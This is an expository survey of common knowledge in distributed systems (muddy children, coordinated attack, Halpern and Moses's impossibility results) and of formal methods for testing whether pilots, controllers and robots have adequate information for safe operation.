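The membership of a group can also change. Alpturer and colleagues consider agents that may crash, and define group knowledge for the agents that have not crashed at a given point. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) also defines common belief for such groups. A common belief can be false, because if a group has no members at some point, everyone in it trivially believes everything. The paper therefore adds a stronger notion, true common belief, which holds only for facts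 that are true.

### Muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle, a particular finite level of knowledge is enough for the muddy children to work out that they are muddy, and the level below it is not. Let m be the statement "at least one child has a muddy forehead", and suppose that k children are muddy. The father announces m and then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that he or she is muddy. The children answer truthfully and simultaneously. They all answer "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy children answer "yes" to the kth.

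If k is more than 1, every child sees a muddy forehead and so knows m before the announcement. Yet without the announcement, no child would ever answer "yes", as Halpern and Moses prove by induction on k. If no child is muddy, everyone answers "no", because the children are truthful. Suppose the claim holds for k muddy children, and consider k + 1. Each muddy child sees k muddy foreheads and hears only "no", just as a clean child does when k children are muddy. The muddy child has the same information as that clean child, so it also answers "no".

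If k = 2 and Alice and Bob are the muddy children, every child sees at least one muddy forehead, so E m is true. But Alice cannot rule out a world in which she is clean. In that world, Bob sees no mud, so he cannot rule out that nobody is muddy. A world where m is false is therefore two steps away, so E^2 m is false. In general, each step reduces the number of muddy foreheads by at most one, so it takes k steps to reach the world with no mud. Before the father speaks, E^(k−1) m is true and E^k m is false.

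The father's announcement makes m, the fact that at least one child is muddy, common knowledge, but the k muddy children need only E^k m to work out that they are muddy. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy children, so k = 2. After the announcement, Alice knows that Bob knows m, so when he answers "no" to the first question, she can conclude that he sees mud on her forehead. If the father had instead told each child m privately, without the others noticing, E^2 m would still be false and Alice could not draw this conclusion.

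### Coordinated attack

For some tasks, no finite level of mutual knowledge is enough. In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978, two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured. Each general's history and clock determine what he does, and if no message gets through, neither attacks. A joint protocol is correct if neither general ever attacks without the other.

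If General A proposes an attack and the generals acknowledge each other's messages, they face the same regress as the sender and receiver of a single bit, because whoever sent the last message does not know whether it arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, so after k deliveries the generals have E^k of "A wants to attack", which is not enough to coordinate the attack.

**Proposition.** Under a correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that both are attacking.

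*Proof.* Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and suppose that ψ is true at some point. At any point that A cannot distinguish from this one, A has the same local state, so he attacks there too. The protocol is correct, so B also attacks there. Hence ψ is true at every point one A-step away and, by the same argument, at every point one B-step away. The argument applies again at each of those points, so ψ is true at every point that any number of steps can reach. ∎

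### Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Halpern and Moses describe unreliable communication by two conditions:

1. At any time, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive.
2. If an agent receives nothing during some interval, it cannot rule out that the other agents received nothing then either.

**Theorem 5.** Suppose communication is unreliable in this sense and G has at least two members. Let r be any run, and let r⁻ be a run with the same initial states and clock readings as r, but in which no message arrives before time t. Then, for every φ, C_G φ is true at (r, t) if and only if it is true at (r⁻, t).

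*Proof.* If no message arrives in r before t, each agent has the same history at (r, t) and (r⁻, t), so a single step joins the two points. Otherwise, consider the last message to arrive in r before t, and let i be a member of G other than its recipient. By condition 2, there is a run r′ in which i has the same history up to t and the other agents receive nothing from that moment until t. At least one message fewer arrives in r′ than in r. Agent i cannot distinguish (r, t) from (r′, t), so a step joins them. Repeating this removes all the messages and gives a path from (r, t) to (r⁻, t). The same points are reachable from both ends of a path, so the same facts are common knowledge at both. ∎

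Messages make no difference to what is common knowledge. Under any correct protocol, the generals do not attack if no message arrives, so in that case it is not common knowledge that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, it is not common knowledge in any other run either, so by the proposition they never attack.

The theorem still allows facts to become common knowledge without messages. If all the agents can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

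Halpern and Moses proved the theorem for every definition of knowledge under which an agent knows only truths and its history determines what it knows. The same limit therefore applies to agents with sound bounded knowledge. The proof uses only condition 2, so the result also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time.

### Small uncertainties about time

Even a short, fixed limit on delivery times may not be enough for a message to become common knowledge. Suppose messages between the processors R2 and D2 arrive either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and R2 sends a message that does not include the time. R2 has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell whether the message was fast or slow, so it has to wait another ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another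 ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the message never becomes common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond.

If both processors can see the same clock and R2 includes the sending time in the message, both know at exactly ε seconds after that time that the message has arrived, and this is common knowledge. The clock matters because no member can know that a fact is common knowledge unless the others know it too, so common knowledge has to begin for all members at the same instant. Real systems always have some uncertainty about clocks and delivery times, and Halpern and Moses proved that in such systems no fact becomes common knowledge during a run.

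Yet people reach agreements and follow conventions every day. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) offers two explanations. One is that a model can treat time more coarsely than it really passes. Each child may need 8 to 10 milliseconds to take in the father's words, but a model in which they all hear him in the same round gives the right answers. This simplification is safe if the behavior the task requires is the same in the finer model. It would not be safe if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant.

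The other explanation is that most tasks need less than perfect simultaneity. Fagin and colleagues also reject the idea that common knowledge is hard to attain because it consists of infinitely many facts. If each agent has finitely many local states, common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some large enough k, yet the impossibility results still hold.

### Weaker forms that agents can attain

Common knowledge of φ can also be described as a single state X in which everyone knows both φ and that X holds:

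X ⇔ E_G(φ ∧ X).

Several states satisfy this equation, and common knowledge is the weakest, since all the others imply it. Halpern and Moses defined weaker kinds of group knowledge by replacing E_G, which requires everyone to know at the same time, with a less strict condition.

| Kind of common knowledge | When each member has to know | Coordination it supports | Example of a system that allows it |
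|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Now | Everyone acts at the same instant | The agents share a clock and messages have a known time limit |
| ε-common | At some moment in an interval of length ε that includes now | Everyone acts within ε of one another | A broadcast reaches everyone within ε of one another |
| Eventual | At some time during the run | If one acts, everyone acts at some time | Every message arrives, but with no time limit |
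| Timestamped | When its own clock reads T | Everyone acts when its own clock reads T | Clocks differ by a limited amount and messages have a time limit |

For example, if the messenger always arrives within ε, General A can send "attack" and attack immediately, and B can attack when the message arrives. Timestamped common knowledge suits protocols that proceed in numbered phases, where "the end of phase 2" can serve as the clock reading. If all the clocks agree exactly, timestamped common knowledge is the same as ordinary common knowledge at that reading.

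Halpern and Moses showed that eventual common knowledge cannot be defined as a list of finite levels (everyone will know at some time, everyone will know at some time that everyone will know at some time, and so on). In a run where the generals' messenger always gets through and they acknowledge every message forever, each item on the list is true of "A wants to attack", but eventual common knowledge of it never holds.

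ε-common knowledge and eventual common knowledge do not help when messages may get lost. Halpern and Moses proved that if a group never has one of these kinds of knowledge of a fact in a run without messages, it never has it in any run with the same initial states and clock readings. The generals therefore cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

A *failure* of communication, however, can become ε-common knowledge. Suppose that R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronised clocks and each sends "OK" at every tick, as long as it has received every earlier "OK" on time. If a message goes missing, its intended recipient notices and stops sending, and the other notices one tick later. So the fact that a message has gone missing becomes ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one tick.

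### Preconditions for joint action

The proposition about the generals is a special case of a general principle. By the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, an agent whose local state determines whether it acts must know every necessary condition for its action. Moses extended this to *simultaneous* actions, where whenever one agent performs its action, the others perform theirs.

Suppose the members of G always act simultaneously, and each member's local state determines whether it acts. If ψ is a necessary condition for any one of their actions, then common knowledge of ψ in G, written C_G ψ, is a necessary condition for all of them.

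*Proof.* The actions always occur together, so a necessary condition for one is a necessary condition for all. Thus ψ is a necessary condition for every member's action, and by the single-agent principle each member i knows ψ when it acts. "Agent i knows ψ" is therefore another necessary condition for i's action, and so for everyone's. By the same argument, every member j knows this too, and so on for any chain of members. ∎

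Moses applies this to the firing squad problem. A group must fire together after any member receives a "go" message, and must not fire otherwise. The members can fire only once it is common knowledge that a "go" has arrived. If they all fire as soon as this happens, they fire together, and no correct protocol can let them fire earlier.

Actions that must happen in a fixed order require less knowledge. Suppose that someone must disconnect a cable before a technician tags it, the technician must tag it before a supervisor signs a permit, and the supervisor must sign before an electrician starts work. If each person's local state determines when they act and they remember having acted, Moses's theorem implies that the electrician must know that the supervisor knows that the technician knows that someone has disconnected the cable. The technician does not need to know anything about the electrician.

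These theorems take the agents' protocol as given. The system contains only runs that follow the protocol, so the protocol is common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* drops this assumption. In its example, two agents have to agree on a value, and it is common knowledge that their inputs are 0 and 1. One agent's strategy is to choose the smaller input, but it could have been to choose the larger. The paper proves that the chosen value can be common knowledge only if this agent's strategy is common knowledge too.

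### How much depth amounts to common knowledge

In the generals' problem, knowledge can reach any depth without becoming common. Ben-Zvi and Moses found in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* that this is not always possible when the agents share a clock and know an upper limit on each channel's delivery time.

Ben-Zvi and Moses studied agents who send their entire local state to all their neighbors at every tick. Some unpredictable event happens, such as an input from outside, and d ticks later a group of g agents has E^k knowledge of it. They proved that the event is already common knowledge if k is at least

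M = (g − 1)(d − 1) + 2.

For three agents after four ticks, M is 8. The limit is exact, because in some runs a group has E^(M−1) knowledge of the event but not common knowledge.

The proof looks at how the news spreads. Common knowledge of the event requires a single relay, meaning one agent at one moment, that hears the news early enough that the delivery limits guarantee it will reach every member in time. A long chain such as "C knows that B knows that A knows" requires a sequence of relays, one for each name except the last. The same relay may fill several places in a row in this sequence, but different relays occur at different times, so at most d − 1 of them fit into the available time. A chain of M names has (g − 1)(d − 1) + 1 places, so one relay must fill at least g places in a row. If the names cycle through the group, that relay serves every member, and the event is common knowledge.

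The limit depends on what the agents send. Ben-Zvi and Moses also describe a protocol in which a central agent learns a fact and privately picks a number k. It tells one listener the fact and the number k + 1, and the other the fact and the number k, unless k is 0, in which case it tells the second listener nothing. A listener with the number 5 cannot tell whether the other has 4 or 6. A chain of such possibilities therefore leads down, one number at a time, to a case where one listener has heard nothing. After a single tick, the two listeners have E^k knowledge of the fact, for a k as large as the central agent likes, but the fact never becomes common knowledge.

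### Attacking with a small chance of disagreement

Generals who can tolerate some risk of an uncoordinated attack need only a finite depth of knowledge. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) studied a version with R rounds of messages. An adversary chooses which messages to lose without seeing the generals' random choices. Each general starts in favor of attacking or against it. If anyone is against, nobody may attack. If all are in favor and every message arrives, all must attack. In every other case, the probability that some attack and others do not must be at most ε.

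An earlier algorithm by Varghese and Lynch solves the problem with ε = 1/R. One agent secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each agent tracks its *information level*, which starts at 0 and rises to n + 1 when the agent learns that all the others have reached n. At the end, an agent attacks if it knows that everyone is in favor, knows the secret number, and has a level at least as high as that number. The agents' levels never differ by more than 1, so they disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level, which has probability at most 1/R.

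Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that the information level measures iterated knowledge. If φ describes everyone's starting position, agent i has level n exactly when K_i E^(n−1) φ is true and K_i E^n φ is false. Under the algorithm, an agent therefore attacks if its knowledge is deep enough, and the random number sets the required depth.

They also proved that no algorithm can bring ε, the worst-case risk of disagreement, below 1/R, improving on the previous lower limit of 1/(R + 1). Suppose that everyone is in favor. An agent attacks with probability 1 if every message arrives, and with probability 0 if none does, since it cannot rule out that another agent is against. The proof again uses a path of runs, this time joining these two cases, in which some agent cannot distinguish each run from the next. That agent attacks with the same probability in both runs, and any two agents' probabilities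 in the same run differ by at most ε. With R rounds, the path can be short enough that the probability falls from 1 to 0 in only R changes of at most ε each, so ε must be at least 1/R. With ten rounds, the worst-case risk is at least 10%.

### Adequacy for a team

Moses and Shamo left group knowledge in human-machine teams to future work. Their example is a remote-controlled robot searching a collapsed building, where the designer has to work out what the operator and the robot can know about each other's knowledge. They also asked when it is useful to say that a machine knows what a person knows. Nobody appears to have published a group version of their adequacy test since.

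One could build such a test from the existing definitions by requiring each human member to have a sound epistemic setup and replacing the detection clause with p_bad ⇒ X p_bad, where X is the level of group knowledge that the task needs. As with a single human operator, a designer can check this clause with the possible-worlds knowledge operators before considering anyone's training.

Choosing "everyone knows" for X is very demanding. If p_bad ⇒ E p_bad is valid, then every step from a bad point leads to another bad point. Every path from a bad point therefore does too, and p_bad ⇒ C p_bad is also valid. So if all members of a team recognise every bad state the moment it occurs, they have common knowledge of it. If the team's clocks and messages are even slightly imprecise, no fact becomes common knowledge during a run, so no design can meet this requirement for a fault that develops after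 the run starts. A designer can more realistically require that someone knows at once, or that everyone knows within ε, as R2 and D2 do when a message goes missing.

A test for distributed knowledge would help locate a fault in the design. In the Therac-25 model with at most one edit, p_bad ⇒ D p_bad is valid for the operator and the device together, but p_bad ⇒ S p_bad is not. The machine therefore needs no new sensor to detect the missed edit, but the console and the device have to compare what they have recorded.

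## Other formal tests of an operator's information

Engineers who work on cockpits, industrial controllers and robots have developed tests of whether a person or machine has enough information for a task. Only some of these tests use epistemic logic. The table compares four of them with the adequacy test.

| Method | What plays the part of p_bad | What the analyst works out | What makes the work grow |
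|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | An unacceptable state | Whether some local state of the operator occurs at both bad and acceptable points | The number of points |
| Machine and user models | A state where the user's picture of the machine is wrong | Every reachable pair of a machine state and a user's picture | The product of the two models' sizes |
| Supervisory control | An illegal event that could happen next | Whether a controller able to block the event knows that it is illegal | The number of event sequences, which may be infinite |
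| Robot motion planning | The robot stopping outside its goal | A stopping rule based on the robot's own sensor readings | The number of positions and of sequences of readings |
| Logic of pilot error | An action whose safety conditions are false | A proof that the pilot lacked certain knowledge | The actions and instrument readings to describe by hand |

### Comparing a machine with the user's picture of it

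The test most similar to the adequacy test comes from Michael Heymann, a computer scientist, and Asaf Degani, who worked on cockpit design at NASA. *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* deals with the information in an interface, not its graphics. Heymann and Degani count manuals and training as part of that information, much as an epistemic setup includes learned rules as well as displayed facts.

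Their approach uses three descriptions:

- the machine, as a set of states and the events that move it between them;
- the task, as a grouping of those states into classes that the user has to tell apart;
- the user model, which is the simpler machine that the display and the manual describe.

The analyst starts the machine and the user model together and applies every possible sequence of events to both. This gives a set of pairs, each containing a machine state and the state the user would believe the machine is in. The interface fails if the two states in any pair belong to different classes. It also fails if the machine can make a change that is missing from the user model, or if the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make.

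Degani and Heymann used an airliner's autopilot as a case study. An invented, much simpler autopilot is enough to show the steps:

1. *Machine.* The autopilot climbs towards the altitude that the pilot has selected. As it gets close, it enters "capture" mode and levels off. If the pilot selects a new altitude during capture, the result depends on where capture began. The autopilot goes to the new altitude if this is above the point where capture began. Otherwise it drops the target and keeps climbing.
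2. *Task.* The pilot has to know whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude.
3. *User model.* The display shows the mode, the current altitude and the selected altitude. According to the manual, the autopilot levels off at whatever altitude the pilot selects.
4. *Both together.* The aircraft is passing 9,700 feet in capture mode, with 10,000 feet selected, and the pilot selects 9,400. If capture began at 9,200 feet, the aircraft returns to 9,400, as the user model predicts. If capture began at 9,500 feet, the aircraft climbs without limit, while in the user model it is levelling off.

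The manual's rule is false in the second case, so the rules clause of soundness fails. Correcting the manual would fix this, but the display is the same in both cases, so the pilot still could not tell which one she was in. The designer has to display the altitude at which capture began, or make the autopilot always accept the new altitude.

Nothing is wrong with the aircraft at 9,700 feet in either case, so the pilot's problem is predicting what it will do next. An analyst can still express this as an adequacy question by letting p_bad be "selecting 9,400 feet now would cause an unlimited climb". Whether p_bad holds depends on the present state, but the pilot's local state does not determine it, so no epistemic setup makes the system adequate.

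The comparison takes little computation, since a machine with 1,000 states and a user model with 20 have at most 20,000 pairs of states. Heymann and Degani also turned the check into a design procedure that generates an interface and a manual from the machine and the task. Both have to be correct for the task and as short as possible. To shorten them, the designer can merge machine states that the user never needs to tell apart. Two states qualify if they belong to the same class and every event takes them to states that can also be merged. This addresses Moses and Shamo's worry that a display for every relevant fact would overwhelm the operator.

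### Searching every state by computer

Model checking automates this kind of search. The analyst writes a model of the system and a property it should have, and a program examines every reachable state. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the failure. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews how researchers have applied model checking and computer-assisted proof to people working with automation.

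Much of this work checks the interface alone, without any model of the user. José Campos and Michael Harrison sorted the usual properties into four groups:

- *reachability*: the user can get the interface into a given state;
- *visibility*: an action eventually produces visible feedback;
- *task-related*: the interface supports what the user is trying to do;
- *reliability*: the interface behaves in ways that support safe use.

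Campos and Harrison tested a medical syringe pump this way, using a property for each pair of its 54 interface states to show how to get from one to the other. Other researchers have checked a car's air-conditioning panel, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and cockpit interfaces to an autopilot. In the later *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues built their model of a safety-critical aerospace interface from its operations manual.

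An interface can pass such checks without giving its user adequate knowledge. For example, the single "wheels up" indicator gives the pilot visible feedback when she lowers the gear but does not show whether the gear has locked.

Other researchers include the operator's behavior in the model. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, describe an operator's job as a hierarchy of activities, each with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. Their software translates the hierarchy into a model checker's language, and they applied it to a driver using cruise control. A successful check proves that the system stays safe if the model is accurate and the operator follows the described procedure. Here p_bad corresponds to any violation of the safety property, and the check does not test whether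 the operator would recognise one.

The main obstacle is that the number of states multiplies with each new component. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations. Model checkers use compact representations to cope with this, but Bolton and colleagues' review found that formal verification scales less well than simulation. Continuous quantities such as speed are even harder to handle, and the reviewed techniques could manage no more than about half a dozen. Computer-assisted proof avoids this growth in states, but it needs experts to guide it and is less likely to reveal unanticipated problems.

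These limits matter in aviation, where speed and altitude vary continuously. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines Tarom flight 381, on which an Airbus speed-protection function surprised the pilots. It combines model checking with simulation because model checking alone has difficulty with such a system.

### Controllers that must block an illegal event

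In the theory of discrete-event systems, engineers describe a process, called the *plant*, by the sequences of events it can produce. A specification marks some of these sequences as legal. Several controllers watch the plant. Each sees only some kinds of event and can block only some kinds, and they cannot communicate. One controller's block is enough to prevent an event. The aim is to allow every legal sequence and no others.

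Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, restated this problem in Halpern and Moses's framework. A point is a sequence of events so far, and a controller's local state is the part of the sequence that it has seen. For an event e, let *can_e* mean that e could happen next, and let *legal_e* mean that e could happen next and the resulting sequence would be legal. Ricker and Rudie call a system *Kripke-observable* if, for every event e,

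can_e ∧ ¬legal_e ⇒ K_i ¬legal_e for some controller i that can block e.

The left-hand side corresponds to p_bad. It concerns the next event, so a controller that knows of the danger can still prevent it, unlike an operator who recognises a bad state only after it occurs.

**Theorem 6.** Suppose each controller's local state determines what it blocks. The controllers can enforce the specification if and only if the condition holds after every legal sequence.

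*Proof.* Suppose the condition holds, and let each controller block e exactly when it knows ¬legal_e. If e could happen next and would be illegal, some controller blocks it. If e would be legal, then by the knowledge axiom no controller knows ¬legal_e, so no controller blocks it.

Conversely, suppose that the controllers enforce the specification, and that after some legal sequence e could happen and would be illegal. Some controller i must block it. If i did not know ¬legal_e, there would be a point where i had the same local state and e was legal. Controller i would block e there too, and so prevent a legal sequence. ∎

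Ricker and Rudie's version also applies the condition after illegal sequences, so it fails for some problems that controllers can solve. Suppose a plant's only possible first event is illegal, and an event that no controller can block would follow it. Blocking the first event is enough, but their condition still fails at the point after it, which the plant then never reaches.

In one of their examples, events a, b and c can each happen once, and c is legal only after b. Controller 1 sees a and c, controller 2 sees b, and both can block c. Controller 1 can't tell whether b has happened, so while c can still happen, it never knows that c is illegal. Until controller 2 sees b, it knows that c is illegal and blocks it, so controller 1 need not do anything.

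Ricker and Rudie first required some controller to know, for each event, whether it was legal. Halpern pointed out that this was too strong. Suppose controller 1 sees only a and has to block every a after the first, while controller 2 sees only b and has to block a after two b's. At the start a is legal, but neither controller knows this, because controller 1 cannot rule out two b's and controller 2 cannot rule out an earlier a. The controllers succeed anyway because they allow events by default. Similarly, the detection clause of adequacy requires an operator to recognise bad states but not acceptable ones.

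Kripke-observability requires only that someone in the group who can prevent an illegal event knows that it is illegal. If this condition fails, the controllers may still have distributed knowledge that the event is illegal, so they could find out by sharing what they have seen. But sharing can come too late. Suppose controller 1 sees a, controller 2 sees b, and c is legal after a then b but illegal after b then a. Once both events have happened, the two records together do not reveal the order. Controller 1 could ask about b as soon as it sees a, but if b might happen before the question arrives, learning that b has happened would not show which event came first.

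In another example, controller 1 asks for help only after it has seen event a, so controller 2 can conclude from the question itself that a has happened and doesn't need to ask anything in return.

Ricker and Rudie do not claim that their version is faster to compute than existing methods. If the plant can run forever, there are infinitely many sequences and so infinitely many points. They suggest looking only a limited number of events ahead, or recording only the set of states the plant could be in. If the plant has n states, recording these sets leaves a controller with at most 2^n − 1 of them to distinguish.

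They saw this approach as a more natural way to think about control, and later work has built on it. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) covers controllers with more choices than "allow" and "block", including decisions that depend on what other controllers decide. Its conditions for solving a problem also specify the actions the controllers must take, so when the conditions fail, a designer can more easily see which requirement to change.

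### A robot that must know it has arrived

A robot with imprecise sensors and motors has to decide when to stop. In *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning*, Brafman, Latombe and Shoham (1993) asked when a robot has a *sound and complete* termination condition for a given starting place and goal. Soundness requires that the robot stop only in the goal, and completeness that it eventually stop. In *Knowledge as a tool in motion planning and uncertainty*, they and Moses then used a logic of time and knowledge to state general conditions under which such a rule exists.

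A stopping rule can depend only on the robot's local state. So, by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, a robot with a sound rule knows it is in the goal whenever it stops.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered squares, starting at 0 and advancing one square per tick. It has to stop in square 10, 11 or 12. Its sensor gives a square number that may be off by one in either direction, and the robot remembers no earlier readings. Compare two rules:

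| Rule | Can the robot stop outside the goal? | Does it always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the reading is exactly 11 | No, since the true square is 10, 11 or 12 | No, since the readings in squares 10, 11 and 12 might be 10, 12 and 13 |
| Stop if the reading is 11 or more | No, since the robot cannot get such a reading before square 10, and always gets one by square 12 | Yes |

Both rules carry out the instruction "stop when you know that you are in the goal". Under the rule "exactly 11", some runs continue past square 12, so a moving robot with a reading of 12 might be in square 13 and does not know that it is in the goal. Under the rule "11 or more", no run continues past square 12, so a robot with the same reading knows that it is in the goal. What the robot knows depends on which runs are possible, and these depend on its own rule. A designer therefore cannot always work out what the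 robot knows before choosing the rule.

The robot needs to know that it has arrived, which is a good outcome, whereas an operator with adequate knowledge has to recognise a bad one. Completeness is also less demanding than the detection clause. Under the better rule, the robot may pass through square 10 with a reading of 10 without knowing that it is in the goal, but this does no harm because it finds out in time to stop.

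If the robot remembers its readings, it may be able to stop sooner or more reliably, but the designer has far more cases to consider. With three possible readings at each tick, there are up to 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of readings after ten ticks.

### Inferring what a pilot did not know

The methods so far start from a design and work out what an agent can know. In *Formal analysis of pilot error with agent safety logic*, Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe instead started from a pilot's action and inferred what knowledge the pilot must have lacked. They applied a logic of knowledge, belief and safe action to several accidents. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2018) extended this logic to actions that change the situation.

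Let s be the statement that the conditions for an action's safety are met. Suppose that s is false and the pilot acts anyway. Ahrenbach's argument runs as follows:

1. Pilots act only if they believe that the action is safe, so the pilot believes s.
2. Whoever believes something also believes that they know it, so the pilot believes that they know s.
3. The pilot's beliefs are consistent, and the pilot believes whatever they know. So the pilot does not know that they do not know s.
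4. Since s is false, the pilot does not know s.

The pilot thus does not know s and does not know that they do not know it, which contradicts negative introspection. The logic has to leave out that axiom, because otherwise no pilot in it could take an unsafe action.

Ahrenbach's main case is Air France flight 447. Ice probably blocked a speed sensor, the airspeed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot pulled the nose up hard, and Ahrenbach infers that the pilot thought the protection was still on. Ahrenbach used the proof assistant Coq to check the conclusion for this case and for unsafe actions in general.

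Ahrenbach draws two safety requirements from this analysis:

- *Safety negative introspection*: ¬s ⇒ K¬K s. If the action is unsafe, the pilot knows that they do not know it to be safe.
- *Unsafety delivery*: ¬s ⇒ K¬s. If the action is unsafe, the pilot knows that it is unsafe.

Unsafety delivery is the detection clause with ¬s in place of p_bad and a different notion of knowledge. It implies safety negative introspection, but the converse does not hold. For example, in the possible-worlds sense, the driver in the silent-fault world knows that she does not know whether the fluid is fine, but she does not know that it is low. Safety negative introspection always holds under the S5 axioms, so it can only be a useful requirement for agents whose knowledge does not satisfy those axioms.

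Researchers at Honeywell and SRI International reproduced Ahrenbach and Goodloe's original logic in another proof system for a NASA project. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, confirmed that the proofs were valid but found the approach "not promising". They gave several reasons:

- Nothing in the original logic tied an action to its safety conditions. The same proof would blame a crash on the pilot's ignorance of whether it was Christmas Day. Ahrenbach's later version meets this objection in part, because the analyst assigns safety conditions to each action.
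- A false belief explains the accidents more directly. Alves and colleagues proved, in the same logic, that the pilot of Air India flight 855 falsely believed that the aircraft was banking right.
- The result depends on an unusual set of axioms. With negative introspection added, knowledge and belief become the same thing, and no pilot can believe anything false.
- The accidents were too different to share one cause. On Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperu flight 603, the pilots knew that their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them.

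The objection about false beliefs fits Moses and Shamo's model well. In Copa flight 201, another of Ahrenbach's cases, faulty wiring made the captain's instrument show a left bank, and he rolled the aircraft hard to the right, into a dive. In an epistemic setup, the left bank is a false displayed fact, so the facts clause of soundness fails and there is no need for an axiom about beliefs concerning knowledge. The captain's bounded knowledge was wrong, although a correct backup instrument in the cockpit had the information to correct it.

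Alves and colleagues sketched an alternative that returns to the comparison of machine and user. They wrote one small model of the aircraft and another of the pilot's beliefs, and linked them in a model checker. Their simplified version of flight 447 allows the following sequence:

1. The speed sensors become blocked, so the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection switches off.
2. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
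3. The instruments disagree, and the pilot pulls back on the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

Here the loss of stall protection plays the role of p_bad, and the failure occurs because the pilot's belief about it does not change when the aircraft's state changes. The toy example is meant to test whether the method works, not to reconstruct the accident. Ahrenbach's approach would also take much more work at full scale, since an analyst would have to describe every action and instrument reading in a flight manual, with continuous readings divided into ranges.

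### Evidence from human operators

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that checks the predictions of the adequacy test, or of these epistemic analyses, on human operators. The evidence for the logic of pilot error comes from accident reports chosen because a pilot had acted on a mistake. These cases show that the logic can describe an error after the fact, but not how often pilots with the same gap in their information would act differently, or whether filling the gap would have prevented the crash.

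The prediction that operators cannot reliably tell apart two situations in which all their information is the same hardly needs testing. Experiments would be more useful for checking a model's assumptions, such as which indicators operators notice, what they remember of their own actions, and which conclusions they draw without effort. In their review, Bolton and colleagues treat formal verification as a complement to experiments with people, because an experiment can measure how operators behave but cannot cover every combination of conditions.
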